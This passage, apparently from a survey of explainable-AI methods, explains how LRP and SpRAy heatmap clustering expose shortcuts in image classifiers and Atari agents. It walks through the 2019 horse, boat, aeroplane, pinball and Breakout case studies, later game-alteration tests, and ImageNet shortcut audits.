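How the analyst prepares the heatmaps also affects what the clusters can show. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* includes a test on handwritten digits where the confounder was the digit's colour. The researchers did not add up the relevance of each pixel's red, green and blue values, because doing so could have given a red digit and a white digit of the same shape much the same heatmap.

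### Ranking the classes

Each class has its own list of eigenvalues, so an analyst with many classes must choose which to examine first. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the 20 PASCAL VOC classes from smallest to largest second eigenvalue, and the horse class came first for the Fisher vector classifier. To compare classes of different sizes, they used the normalised Laplacian, which divides each entry of L by the square root of the product of the two heatmaps' degrees. Its eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 2. In the six-heatmap example with a joining edge of 0.1, the first three are 0, 0.031 and 1.5.

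Someone still has to decide from the eigenvalues how many clusters each class has, which is impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* replaces this judgement with a score, τ. The program clusters each class several times, with different methods or numbers of clusters. It then applies Fisher discriminant analysis to each clustering, which finds the directions in the spectral embedding along which the clusters are furthest apart relative to their own spread. This gives each clustering a separability score, and τ is the average of these scores.

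In the example with six heatmaps, the score depends on the weight of the edge joining the two clusters. Along the second eigenvector, the scatter between the clusters is about 350 times the scatter within them when the weight is 0.1, but only about 6 times when it is 1.

In a test on coloured digits, τ was a useful but imperfect indicator of reliance on a shortcut. The researchers trained ten models, one for each digit, and coloured 20% of the training images of that digit. They then tested each model on digits that were all in that colour, to see how far the colour misled it. Six models had a high τ, and five of them classified fewer than 30% of the coloured digits correctly. The sixth, for the digit 1, was comparatively accurate despite its high τ. The model for the digit 8 had a τ close to zero, yet it often misclassified other coloured digits as an 8.

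A high τ is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but the model may still rely on a shortcut in a class with a low τ. The researchers concluded the same on ImageNet, where they found a few likely shortcuts by hand even among the 20 classes with the lowest scores.

### Cues with no fixed position

SpRAy in its original form compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it works best when a cue stays in the same place. Suppose a model relies on a logo that fits in one cell of the grid, and each heatmap has one unit of relevance in that cell and none elsewhere. If the logo is in the same cell in two images, the distance between their heatmaps is 0. If it is in different cells, the distance is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, whether the cells are next to each other or at opposite corners. A logo that has moved by one cell therefore looks as different as an unrelated cue. The source tags on the horse photographs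 are always near the bottom, but even they ended up in two clusters, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

A coarser grid makes the clustering less sensitive to movement, but it also merges cues that lie close together. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest applying a Fourier transform to the heatmaps before clustering, although they did not test it. The transform describes a heatmap by the strength of its coarse and fine patterns, which stays the same if the whole pattern moves within the frame.

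For some kinds of image, the analyst can align the heatmaps before grouping them. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) warps every heatmap to a standard brain template, so the same coordinates refer to roughly the same part of the brain in every patient, but no such template exists for photographs of horses or boats.

A more general solution uses the relevance that LRP assigns to channels inside the network, since a channel responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) sums each channel's relevance over all positions, which gives each image a list with one number per channel, and then clusters these lists. If one channel responds to the logo, two images with the logo in opposite corners now have the same description.

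The drawback is that the clusters no longer depend on where a cue was. This matters when a cue is suspicious because of its position, such as a plain blue strip that resembles the sky in the middle of an image but lies along its edge.

Inner layers also help with cues that cover the same pixels. If a whole photograph has both a colour cast and a grainy texture, a heatmap cannot show which one the model used. Delzer and Bender explain that deeper layers often represent such features in separate channels, so SpRAy can still separate the strategies there. The clustering works even though a person can't view the relevance in those layers as a meaningful picture.

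The layer that gives the most distinct clusters varies by class. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* compares several depths of the VGG-16 network for three ImageNet classes. The clusters for "laptop" and "mountain bike" were most distinct at the input, while those for "swimming trunks" were most distinct at an intermediate layer. The researchers suggest that more complex cues separate better in deeper layers, but three classes are limited evidence.

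Cluster descriptions based on channels can also be used to check new predictions. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) summarises the usual strategies for a class as prototypes and compares each new prediction with them. In one unusual case, a fence contributed strongly to the prediction but not to the prototype. Such comparisons could warn a user about a single decision after the developer has finished the audit.

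Concept relevance propagation (CRP) restricts relevance to chosen channels. Delzer and Bender use it to produce the heatmaps that they cluster with SpRAy. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) recommends using CRP alongside SpRAy to inspect individual channels, because some systematic errors do not show up as clusters.

Analysing explanations across a whole dataset can reveal a shortcut that several classes share, which is easy to overlook when analysing one class at a time. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) starts from an image of a safe with a watermark across the middle. The researchers switched off the 20 most relevant filters that responded to the watermark and found that these had helped the model recognise the safe but were not decisive. They then searched for other images in which the same filters were highly relevant, and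 found that the model used the watermark to recognise several classes.

### What the analyst has to decide

SpRAy produces clusters, and a person has to work out what each one means. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes three programs that make this easier. Zennit computes the heatmaps, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy, a web application, shows the images, heatmaps, two-dimensional map, clusters and eigenvalues side by side. CoRelAy stores intermediate results, so the analyst can change one setting without repeating the whole calculation. The analysis can generally run on a single machine, even for ImageNet.

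Anders and colleagues demonstrate the tools on the horse photographs. They start with the maps of the different classes. The birds form one even cloud, while the horses have several small clusters away from the main group. A small, remote cluster is worth checking because the model may have learned a special rule for those few images. The analyst selects the points in one such cluster and sees that all the photographs have a copyright notice at the bottom. This only suggests that the model uses the notice, so the analyst overlays the heatmaps, which confirm that the relevance is there. Anders and colleagues already knew about these notices, so the demonstration shows how the tools work but is not an independent test of whether an analyst would find an unknown shortcut.

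They interpret the even cloud of birds as a sign that the model learned a coherent and robust strategy. The strategy does seem coherent, but an even cloud is weak evidence that it is robust. A model that recognises cows by the grass would use the same shortcut on 98% of the cow photographs in the earlier example, and their heatmaps could easily form one large cluster. SpRAy is good at finding shortcuts that set some images apart from the rest of their class. To find a shortcut that the model uses on almost every image in a class, the analyst also has to look at the heatmaps in the main cluster.

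The most distinct cluster may also be harmless. For the "swimming trunks" class, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* measures how much each of 32 clusters contributed to the separability score by recalculating the score without that cluster. The two that contributed most contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare upper bodies, which the researchers considered a shortcut because a bare chest should not count as evidence of swimming trunks.

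Calculations on the heatmaps could not have settled that question, because the answer depends on what the model is for. In a specialised field, recognising the cue may require an expert. A radiologist might know that a bright line on a scan comes from the equipment, while a programmer might mistake it for anatomy.

Once someone has identified a cluster as a shortcut, the images in it provide a first set of confounder labels. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) uses such labels to estimate a concept direction, which is a direction in the network's internal activations that represents the confounder. Images whose activations point strongly in that direction are candidates for the same label, and these can include affected images outside the original cluster.

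## The 2019 case studies: horse, boat and aeroplane photographs, and two Atari games

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP and SpRAy on two image classifiers and on neural networks that play Atari games. The models are long out of date, but the experiments are still useful evidence about the methods. The evidence is stronger for the photographs, because the researchers edited the suspected cues and checked how the predictions changed. They only observed the game-playing networks, and later researchers who altered such games found that a plausible reading of a heatmap could be wrong.

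### Two classifiers and one source tag

Both classifiers were meant to identify which of 20 kinds of object a photograph from PASCAL VOC 2007 contained. The Fisher vector classifier learned from that dataset alone. The deep network had been trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories before the researchers trained it further on PASCAL VOC photographs.

Their measure was average precision. To calculate it for horses, one ranks all the test photographs by the model's "horse" score, finds the share of horse photographs from the top of the ranking down to each horse photograph, and averages these shares. A model that ranks every horse above everything else scores 100%. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% and the deep network 81.60%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

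In the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider. On photographs with a source tag in the corner, most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on the tag. These photographs, about a fifth of the class, came from the same horse-themed online archive. Researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

SpRAy divided the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for the horse class into four strategies:

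- recognising a horse and rider
- recognising a source tag in an upright photograph
- recognising a source tag in a wide photograph
- recognising wooden hurdles and other surroundings of competitive riding

The eigenvalues had clear gaps after both the third and the fourth, so an analyst could also have chosen three clusters. With three clusters or four, only one of the strategies depends on the horse.

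The researchers then tested the tag directly by editing it out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and the relevance in the corner vanished while the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The deep network's prediction hardly changed. The researchers also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in it, but detected one after they pasted a source tag into the corner. The untagged picture is a useful control, because the meadow alone might have counted as evidence for a horse.

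These edits are good evidence that the tag caused the predictions. They don't show how often the tag was decisive, because the paper shows individual pictures and does not count how many tagged photographs the classifier would miss without their tags. A fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, so the classifier could have recognised at most a fifth of them only because of the tag.

### Comparing scores class by class

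Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether ordinary performance figures could have revealed the problem. They tried a method that Rajalingham and colleagues had used in 2018 to compare object recognition in humans, monkeys and deep networks. They recorded each model's performance on each class as a performance signature, then looked for classes where the signatures differed.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network | Difference in points |
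|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 1.15 |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 6.32 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | 9.00 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 24.46 |
| Dog | 42.28% | 76.17% | 33.89 |
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% | 34.87 |

The two models' scores differ most for birds, dogs and sheep. A developer who followed up the largest differences would have looked at horses almost last, although SpRAy's eigenvalues ranked that class first. A small difference on horses is what one would expect if the shortcut works on the test set. The Fisher vector classifier averaged 59.99% over the 20 classes against the network's 72.12%, and the tags and hurdles probably helped it keep up on horses. But a small difference is not a reliable sign of a shortcut, since the two models also scored almost the same on chairs and sofas.

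Another part of Rajalingham and colleagues' method compares performance on photographs with and without a given feature. This comparison did reveal the tag's effect, once SpRAy had identified the tag as a feature to check. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the deep network.

The same comparison gave a misleading result for hurdles. Both models found more of the horses in photographs with hurdles, as they would if they used hurdles as a cue. But the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees. Competition photographers often take jumping horses from the front, which makes them look tall and narrow, and the network was very good at recognising horses in that pose. Because hurdles and this pose occur together, comparing groups of photographs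 cannot separate their effects. The conclusion that the network relied on the pose comes from heatmaps, and editing out the hurdles, as the researchers did with the tags, would test it more directly.

### Boats and the relevance outside the object

The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mostly by the water in the lower part of the picture. The boats themselves often counted against the class because they covered some of the water. A person standing in front of the water also counted against the class, even though almost a third of the boat photographs include people. The classifier predicted "aeroplane" for a photograph of a shipwreck on land, with strong evidence against "boat". In the deep network, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat.

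They report that removing the background weakened the Fisher vector classifier's predictions, but they give no figure for boats, so the evidence that it relied on water is weaker than the evidence that it relied on the tag. Water is also a reasonable cue for sorting holiday pictures, but it works poorly for finding boats in a dry dock.

To measure such reliance on the surroundings, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the boxes that annotators had drawn around every object in the dataset. For each photograph they calculated

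μ = (mean relevance of the pixels outside the box) / (mean relevance of the pixels inside it),

counting only pixels with positive relevance. Suppose 2,000 such pixels inside the box share 6 units of relevance, and 8,000 outside share 12. The means are 0.003 and 0.0015, so μ is 0.5. A ratio below 1 therefore does not mean that most of the relevance lies on the object. In this example, two-thirds of it lies outside.

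The ratio was lower for the deep network than for the Fisher vector classifier in most classes. The network's highest values were for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear in the same cluttered rooms. The researchers suggest that a model scores better on classes where it concentrates on the object. For the Fisher vector classifier, they drew one trend line through all 20 classes and another that left out boats and aeroplanes as outliers. These two exceptions matter more here than the trend, because they are among the classes where the classifier scored well by using the background.

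The 2019 paper gives two reasons for the difference between the models. The Fisher vector classifier describes eight regions of the picture separately, including its quarters and three horizontal bands, which makes it easy to learn a cue that always appears in the same place. The deep network had already been trained on many animal photographs in ImageNet, including zebras and sorrel horses, so it had features for recognising a horse before it encountered any source tags. Both explanations are plausible, but the models differed in design, earlier training and training photographs, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. It is also not evidence that deep networks in general avoid such shortcuts.

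### The blue strips above and below the aeroplanes

The deep network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers shrank each photograph until its longer side was 256 pixels and filled the remaining space by repeating the border pixels. For a wide photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces plain blue strips at the top and bottom.

The researchers had inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing anything wrong with these strips. SpRAy showed unusually large eigengaps for the network's aeroplane class, and a small, separate cluster in which much of the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges. The aeroplane result is better evidence for SpRAy than the horse result, because the researchers had found the source tag in the horse photographs by hand before SpRAy recovered it.

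To test the cue, they compared six ways of making a photograph square:

- repeating the border pixels, as in training
- mirroring the picture at its edges
- cropping it to its largest central square
- adding strips of sky blue
- adding strips of a single random colour
- adding strips of random noise

Every alternative to repeating the border lowered the average "aeroplane" score on photographs of aeroplanes, noise the most and sky blue only a little. With noise, the relevance at the border disappeared, while the heatmap of the original picture between the strips barely changed.

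Noise could have lowered the score simply because it is unusual in a photograph. The results for photographs without aeroplanes are more convincing. Sky-blue strips raised their "aeroplane" score, whereas mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. Like pasting the source tag onto the car, this test adds the suspected cue where the object is absent. Constant-colour strips also had a larger effect on the roughly 3,800 wide photographs, which need them at the top and bottom, than on the roughly 900 upright ones, which need them at the sides. That fits the cue, because a camera pointed at the sky usually leaves out anything on the ground.

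All of these figures are changes in score, and the paper does not report how many predictions became wrong. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplane itself, and its ratio μ for the class was low, so anyone who checked only that ratio would have missed the strips. The researchers warn that the network might detect many aeroplanes in footage of an empty sky. This prediction is reasonable, but they did not test it.

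### A pinball player that never uses the flippers

The game-playing networks learned by reinforcement learning, in which a network, called the agent, tries actions and adjusts its parameters to collect more reward. The agent's input is the last four frames of the game, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. For each possible action, it computes a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward after that action. It takes a random action one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to the highest Q-value, so each heatmap shows which parts of the screen contributed to that estimate.

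In *Video Pinball*, the agent scored better than humans without using the flippers, the levers that keep the ball from falling out at the bottom. It steered the ball only by nudging the table. At first, the relevance was on the ball and a pipe at the top right. The agent sent the ball through this pipe exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. During this phase, the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes also had relevance. After the fourth pass, the relevance moved from the icons to a pipe at the top left, and the agent repeatedly sent the ball through that one. The flippers had almost no relevance throughout.

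A real pinball machine ends the player's turn after a few hard shoves, but the Atari version allows enough nudging to control the ball. The agent would therefore fail on a real table. This failure differs from the source tag problem because the agent followed the ball and the pipes, which are proper parts of the game, and earned the reward it was trained to pursue. The problem here is in the game's rules, which reward something its designers probably did not intend.

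Attribution was also less necessary here than for the photographs. A record of the agent's actions would show that it nudged the table and did not use the flippers. The heatmaps are the basis for a more specific claim, that the agent used the icons to keep count. One could test this by hiding the icons and seeing whether the agent still moved on after four passes, but the researchers did not alter the game.

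### The Breakout agent and its tunnel

In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets above the bricks and knocks out many of them without the player's help.

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied how this strategy developed. They trained six agents and saved each one 200 times, after every 100,000 parameter updates. They then recorded a game by a fully trained agent and computed heatmaps for the same frames with every saved version. Using the same frames matters, because an early version would hardly ever have dug a tunnel itself. For the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, they calculated the relative relevance

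r = (relevance on the object / relevance in the whole frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object).

An object that covers 0.5% of the frame and has 5% of the relevance gets r = 10, so its pixels are ten times as relevant as the average pixel.

The ball became relevant first, before the agents could play with any skill, and the paddle followed a few saved versions later. After about 40 versions, the agents began trying to dig tunnels. Relevance on the tunnel rose until about the 80th version and then stayed nearly constant.

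The researchers repeated the measurement with other network designs. A network with one fewer convolutional layer took about five versions longer to focus on the ball and paddle. A network with only one fully connected layer focused on them early but never on the tunnel, and it returned only three out of four balls. The researchers also varied the size of the replay memory, the store of past game situations from which the agent learns. With the largest memory, the shift towards the tunnel came later and more abruptly, perhaps because poorly played early games stayed in memory for longer.

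In contrast, sensitivity analysis of the same agents gave the highest scores around the ball instead of on it, and gave the tunnel no noticeable score at any stage. Lapuschkin and colleagues take this as an advantage of LRP, since the agents did dig tunnels. But the cleared bricks are black, and they get relevance only through the w-squared rule in the lowest layer. This rule ignores brightness, so a filter that responds to the edge of the remaining bricks also passes relevance to the gap beside them. The increase in relevance over training is real, because the rule and the frames stayed the same. It shows that the region around the gap came to matter more, but not that the agent aims at tunnels.

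The agents also had a weakness that did not show in their scores. Sometimes, when an agent lost a ball late in the game with the paddle away from the centre, it failed to press the button that brings a new ball into play. In one such case, recorded with random actions switched off, the paddle was already at the right edge of the screen and the agent kept choosing to move right. The screen did not change, so the network received the same input and chose the same action indefinitely. In normal play, one action in ten was random, which eventually restarted the game. The researchers suggest that the agent had seen too few nearly empty screens in training. It had learned to press the button at the start of a game, but not when the screen looked different.

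### Game phases as clusters

Lapuschkin and colleagues also ran SpRAy on about 95 seconds of play from each game, treating each moment as one example. The raw frames split into many small clusters, while the heatmaps formed fewer, larger ones, which matched phases of the game.

In *Breakout*, two eigenvalues were close to zero. The largest cluster covered the early game, when most of the wall was still standing, and another covered the end, when the ball was above the wall. In *Video Pinball*, three eigenvalues were close to zero. One cluster covered the agent's attempts to reach the pipe at the top right, about 30% of the recording. The other two covered the repeated trips through the pipe at the top left, about half of the recording, with the ball high in one cluster and low in the other.

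The clusters recovered the phases, but clusters are not the same as strategies. The two *Video Pinball* clusters for the left pipe belong to one strategy and differ mainly in where the ball was, because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position and relevance follows the ball. The researchers also knew the phases from watching the games and analysed only one recording of each game, so the analysis demonstrates SpRAy but doesn't test whether it can find an unknown strategy.

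### What happens when the game changes

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, objected to this way of interpreting game-playing agents. They examined 90 papers and collected 46 claims that relied on saliency maps, a general name for heatmaps of important pixels. Of these, 40 used the maps to explain what an agent had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

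They proposed stating each such claim as a prediction and testing it by changing the game. For example, if an agent has learned to aim the ball at a tunnel, the tunnel should remain salient when it is moved. They used versions of *Breakout* and *Amidar*, a maze game, in which they could set the position of every object. Their saliency maps came from gradients, from blurring small regions and from masking whole objects.

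In *Breakout*, the original saliency map strongly highlighted the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle too, or mirroring the whole scene, did not restore the pattern. The high saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position, which should not happen if the agent had learned a general rule about tunnels.

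In their first *Amidar* test, Atrey and colleagues changed the score displayed on the screen, which was often as salient as the player's own figure. They fixed it, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. The agent collected different amounts of reward in each case, often because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency was at most 0.27. They conclude that the saliency maps do not determine how the agent behaves. That is right, but the result also supports using the maps to find possible shortcuts to investigate. The displayed score has no role in the maze, yet changing it affected the agent's play, so an analyst would have been right to look into it.

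In the other *Amidar* test, an enemy's distance from the player was almost unrelated to its saliency over 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies closer or further away made practically no difference. People watching the maps had the mistaken impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player.

This objection has little force against the 2019 paper's findings about the source tag and the padding, where the researchers added or removed the cue and the predictions changed accordingly. It does apply to the games. For *Breakout*, Lapuschkin and colleagues varied the training time, the network and its memory, but they never moved the tunnel. Their measurements are therefore compatible with both an agent that aims at any gap and one that has learned a routine for the sides of the wall.

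The objection does not refute Lapuschkin and colleagues' results either. Atrey and colleagues trained their agents with a different algorithm and did not use LRP. The agent may also never have met a tunnel in an unusual place during training, in which case it could have learned to use tunnels only at the sides. Lapuschkin and colleagues' measurements concern those side columns, so they still support the narrower claim that the agent learned to use tunnels there. Their description of the agent as having an "understanding" of the game lacks support, even with the word in quotation marks.

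### Later tests of shortcuts in Atari agents

Small networks trained on a single game are strong players by current standards. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a comparison by Huo and colleagues in which agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, beat general vision-language models on 14 of 16 Atari games. In several recent experiments, researchers tested such agents by changing the game after training.

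Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a shortcut in *Pong*, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball, so the correlation between the vertical positions of that paddle and the ball is above 99%. An agent can therefore place its own paddle by watching the opponent's instead of the ball.

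The researchers discovered this shortcut with an agent that turns the screen into a list of objects, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and chooses its action with a decision tree that a person can read. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both this agent and ordinary deep networks dropped to the level of random play. The readable agent could play both versions of the game when trained without any information about the opponent, which shows that the shortcut was unnecessary.

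The heatmaps of the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a human player would also watch, so the maps looked reassuring. They did include the opponent's paddle, which the shortcut relied on, but a paddle in *Pong* doesn't look suspicious the way a source tag on a horse photograph does. A heatmap shows which pixels contributed but not what the network computed from them, so it is much less useful when the shortcut relies on an object that belongs in the picture.

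*Kangaroo*, another game in the same paper, has a problem more like the one in *Video Pinball*. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Deep networks got fairly high scores this way without completing the level. Removing a cue would not help here, so the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the young kangaroo, and their agent then completed the level.

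Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for such failures across many games. They argue that a lower score on a harder version of a game proves little, since humans also do worse, so they mostly made the games easier. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In *Kangaroo*, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games, played it for 15 minutes and then played its altered version. Human scores rose in 13 of the games, fell slightly in one and fell clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, which had a new maze. The most robust type of deep agent lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other types lost more.

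The contrast is large, but it is limited as evidence of shortcuts for two reasons. First, the researchers picked these 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the figures do not represent a typical alteration. Performance also fell across a wider set of about 30, though, so the selection does not explain the whole effect. Second, a lower score does not identify a cue. An agent that has only seen moving cars may fail on a road of stationary ones because its learned rule happens to give poor actions there, even if it never relied on anything as specific as the opponent's paddle. The researchers count all such failures as reliance on shortcuts, which is a broader sense of the word than the one in which the source tag is a shortcut.

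Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, made these tests faster and more flexible by rewriting more than 45 Atari games so that they run on graphics processors and anyone can edit their rules. An agent that learns from the screen can finish 100 million steps of training in under an hour. The researchers measure the effect of an alteration by the performance change

PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|,

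where S is the agent's score, R is the score of random play, and the subscripts stand for the modified and the original game. Suppose an agent scores 18 in the original game and −1 in the modified one, and random play scores −20 in both. The agent's lead over random play has fallen from 38 to 19, so PC is −0.5. A value of −1 means that the agent is no better than random.

They trained PPO agents on 15 of the games, including *Breakout* and *Pong*, and tested them on altered versions without further training. PC was negative for most alterations, including some that made the game easier. In several games, changing only how the objects looked made agents that learn from the screen fail.

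The researchers caution that some alterations change the objective or the best strategy, which makes a lower score hard to interpret. Someone also has to decide what to alter. Making the opponent invisible was an informative test in *Pong* because the decision tree had already pointed to the opponent's paddle. An ordinary deep network has no such tree, but a heatmap can at least suggest which objects to move or hide first.

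## Audits of ImageNet and of models trained without labels

ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training photographs each, so nobody can go through its heatmaps by hand as Lapuschkin and colleagues did for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. Researchers have looked for shortcuts in ImageNet with SpRAy and with methods for inspecting neurons, and the number they report depends heavily on what they count as a shortcut. Models trained without labels have similar flaws, which classifiers built on them can inherit.

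### What SpRAy found in ImageNet

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* applies SpRAy to VGG-16. The researchers ranked the classes by τ, which measures how cleanly a class's heatmaps separate into clusters, and looked for shortcuts in the highest-ranked classes. The laptop class scored very high because it contains many near copies of one picture, a computer-drawn laptop lid seen from the same angle on a white background.

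The researchers tested the ranking by checking 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher τ strongly indicated a suspected shortcut. In the other two groups, the ranking was little better than chance. The researchers used their own judgment of what counted as a shortcut, so others might have labelled some classes differently.

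A cluster shows only that a cue has relevance in some images of one class. To measure how much the network depended on such cues, the researchers cut several out of the photographs and pasted them into every validation image from 100 classes. They then compared two versions of the network. Both had the same extra training, one on the ordinary photographs and the other with the cue added to photographs of all classes, so that it no longer indicated any one class. If the first version relied on the cue, the second should do better on the altered images. The comparison also controls for the pasted cue covering part of the object, since that would affect both versions.

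| Class | Suspected shortcut | Advantage of the version trained to ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Outlines of puzzle pieces | Large |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle | Clear |
| Stole (a long shawl) | Head of a shop mannequin | Slight |
| Garbage truck | Watermark at the bottom left | Very slight at most |
| Carton | Small Alibaba watermark at the bottom right | None visible |
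| Stole | Rounded corners of the picture | None visible |

The outlines of interlocking pieces in jigsaw puzzle images had the largest effect, but they are the least convincing example of a shortcut. They are a reasonable sign of a jigsaw puzzle, and the researchers note that nothing else defines the class in many of these images. The characters on the cartons are a better example because they have nothing to do with cardboard boxes.

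The researchers were surprised that adding the watermark to other pictures hardly changed the accuracy, because the garbage truck heatmaps had highlighted it strongly. A cue can add to the score of a photograph that already shows a garbage truck but be too weak to change the answer for a picture of something else. The Alibaba watermark may have had little effect because it appears in many classes and is so close to the edge that cropping probably removed it from many training images.

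A mannequin's head looks different in every photograph, so pasting in one example is a limited test. The researchers also estimated a concept direction for mannequin heads and added it to the network's internal activations. They scaled each image's scores so that the largest was 1. At one intermediate layer, the average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, while the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. But heatmaps for the direction at that layer covered both the head and the stole. At a deeper layer, the direction picked out almost only the head, and adding it there did not raise the score for "stole" above that of the correct class. The mannequin head probably contributed to the prediction, but the largest changes in score may partly reflect the stole.

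### Searches that start from neurons

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, inspected neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. The network was trained on images altered to mislead it (adversarial training), and people can usually recognise what the neurons of such a network respond to. For each class, Singla and Feizi chose the five neurons that contributed most to the class score on average.

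Five crowd workers judged each neuron. They saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to activate it more. They decided whether it responded to the main object, to a separate object or to the background. A neuron counted as spurious if most workers chose a separate object or the background. The study covered 232 classes, including those on which several networks did especially well or badly. Of the 1,160 neurons, 160 were spurious, spread across 93 classes.

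Singla and Feizi next used the neurons' heatmaps to mark spurious regions and parts of the object in more than 50,000 images, then added noise to one or the other. For "drake", a male duck, noise in a spurious region lowered accuracy by more than 40 points, while noise on the duck lowered it by less than five. Across four ordinary networks, they found no significant difference between the effects of noise in the two places. This is good evidence that the networks use an object's surroundings, but it does not show that the surroundings alone would lead a network to name the object.

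Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, set that stricter requirement. They call a cue harmful if it triggers the class when the object is absent. Their method also looks at combinations of neurons instead of single ones. For each class, it takes every neuron's contribution to the class score and applies principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most across the training images. The class score then equals

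f(x) = Σ α_l(x) + constant,

where α_l(x) is the amount that component *l* adds for image x.

A bird feeder might slightly raise the activation of three neurons that also respond to hummingbirds. Someone examining the neurons one at a time would see mostly birds, but if all three rise together whenever there is a feeder, the analysis can collect that joint change in one component. Something like this happened in the hummingbird class, where about 15% of the training photographs show a feeder and another 15% show part of one.

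A researcher looked at ten components for each of the 1,000 classes. For each component, the researcher saw real photographs and a synthetic picture, which a program made by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to increase α_l. If the synthetic picture showed a feeder without a bird and the network confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone was probably enough for that classification. Each class took about 45 seconds, so the search took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. After a second person checked them, 322 remained, in 233 classes.

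Neuhaus and colleagues then searched OpenImages, a collection of nine million photographs, for real examples of a cue without its object. They found 77 photographs without a hummingbird that all four of their test networks classified as one. The networks also classified graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Two of the feeder photographs showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class. Like the sports car with the pasted source tag, these photographs show that the cue alone can produce the classification, but they are unedited.

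For 100 of the cues, they collected 75 photographs each that show the cue without the class object, and measured how well a network separates these from real photographs of the class. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random photograph of the class gets a higher class score than a random photograph with only the cue. The network ConvNeXt-L averaged 0.803 when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, in which some of the cues, such as bird feeders and flags, have their own classes. Models first trained on billions of captioned web images did no better than that.

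These averages are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often a shortcut causes errors in ordinary use. Neuhaus and colleagues included a photograph only if at least two of their four test networks got it wrong. This selection makes networks similar to those four look worse.

### Why the counts differ

| Search | What people judged | Classes | Human effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
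| *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* | Clusters of heatmaps | 1,000 ranked, 103 checked by hand | Not stated | A few cues tested, no total |
| Singla and Feizi | Single neurons | 232 | 5,800 judgements | 160 spurious neurons in 93 classes |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | Combinations of neurons | 1,000 | About 13 hours, plus a second check | 322 harmful cues in 233 classes |

The neuron search found a problem in 40% of its classes and the component search in 23%, but the neuron search isn't necessarily more sensitive, because its criterion was looser. Singla and Feizi's workers only had to see a separate object in the background, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues also required signs that the cue could trigger the class by itself. Neuhaus and colleagues credit the neuron method with 630 spurious features in 357 classes, a total that presumably includes later work on more classes.

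They also applied their own method to Singla and Feizi's network. For the hummingbird class, the five most important neurons all responded to similar images and none revealed the feeder, but one of the top five components did. The neuron search had also missed the cues for freight cars and koalas, although the network relied on them too.

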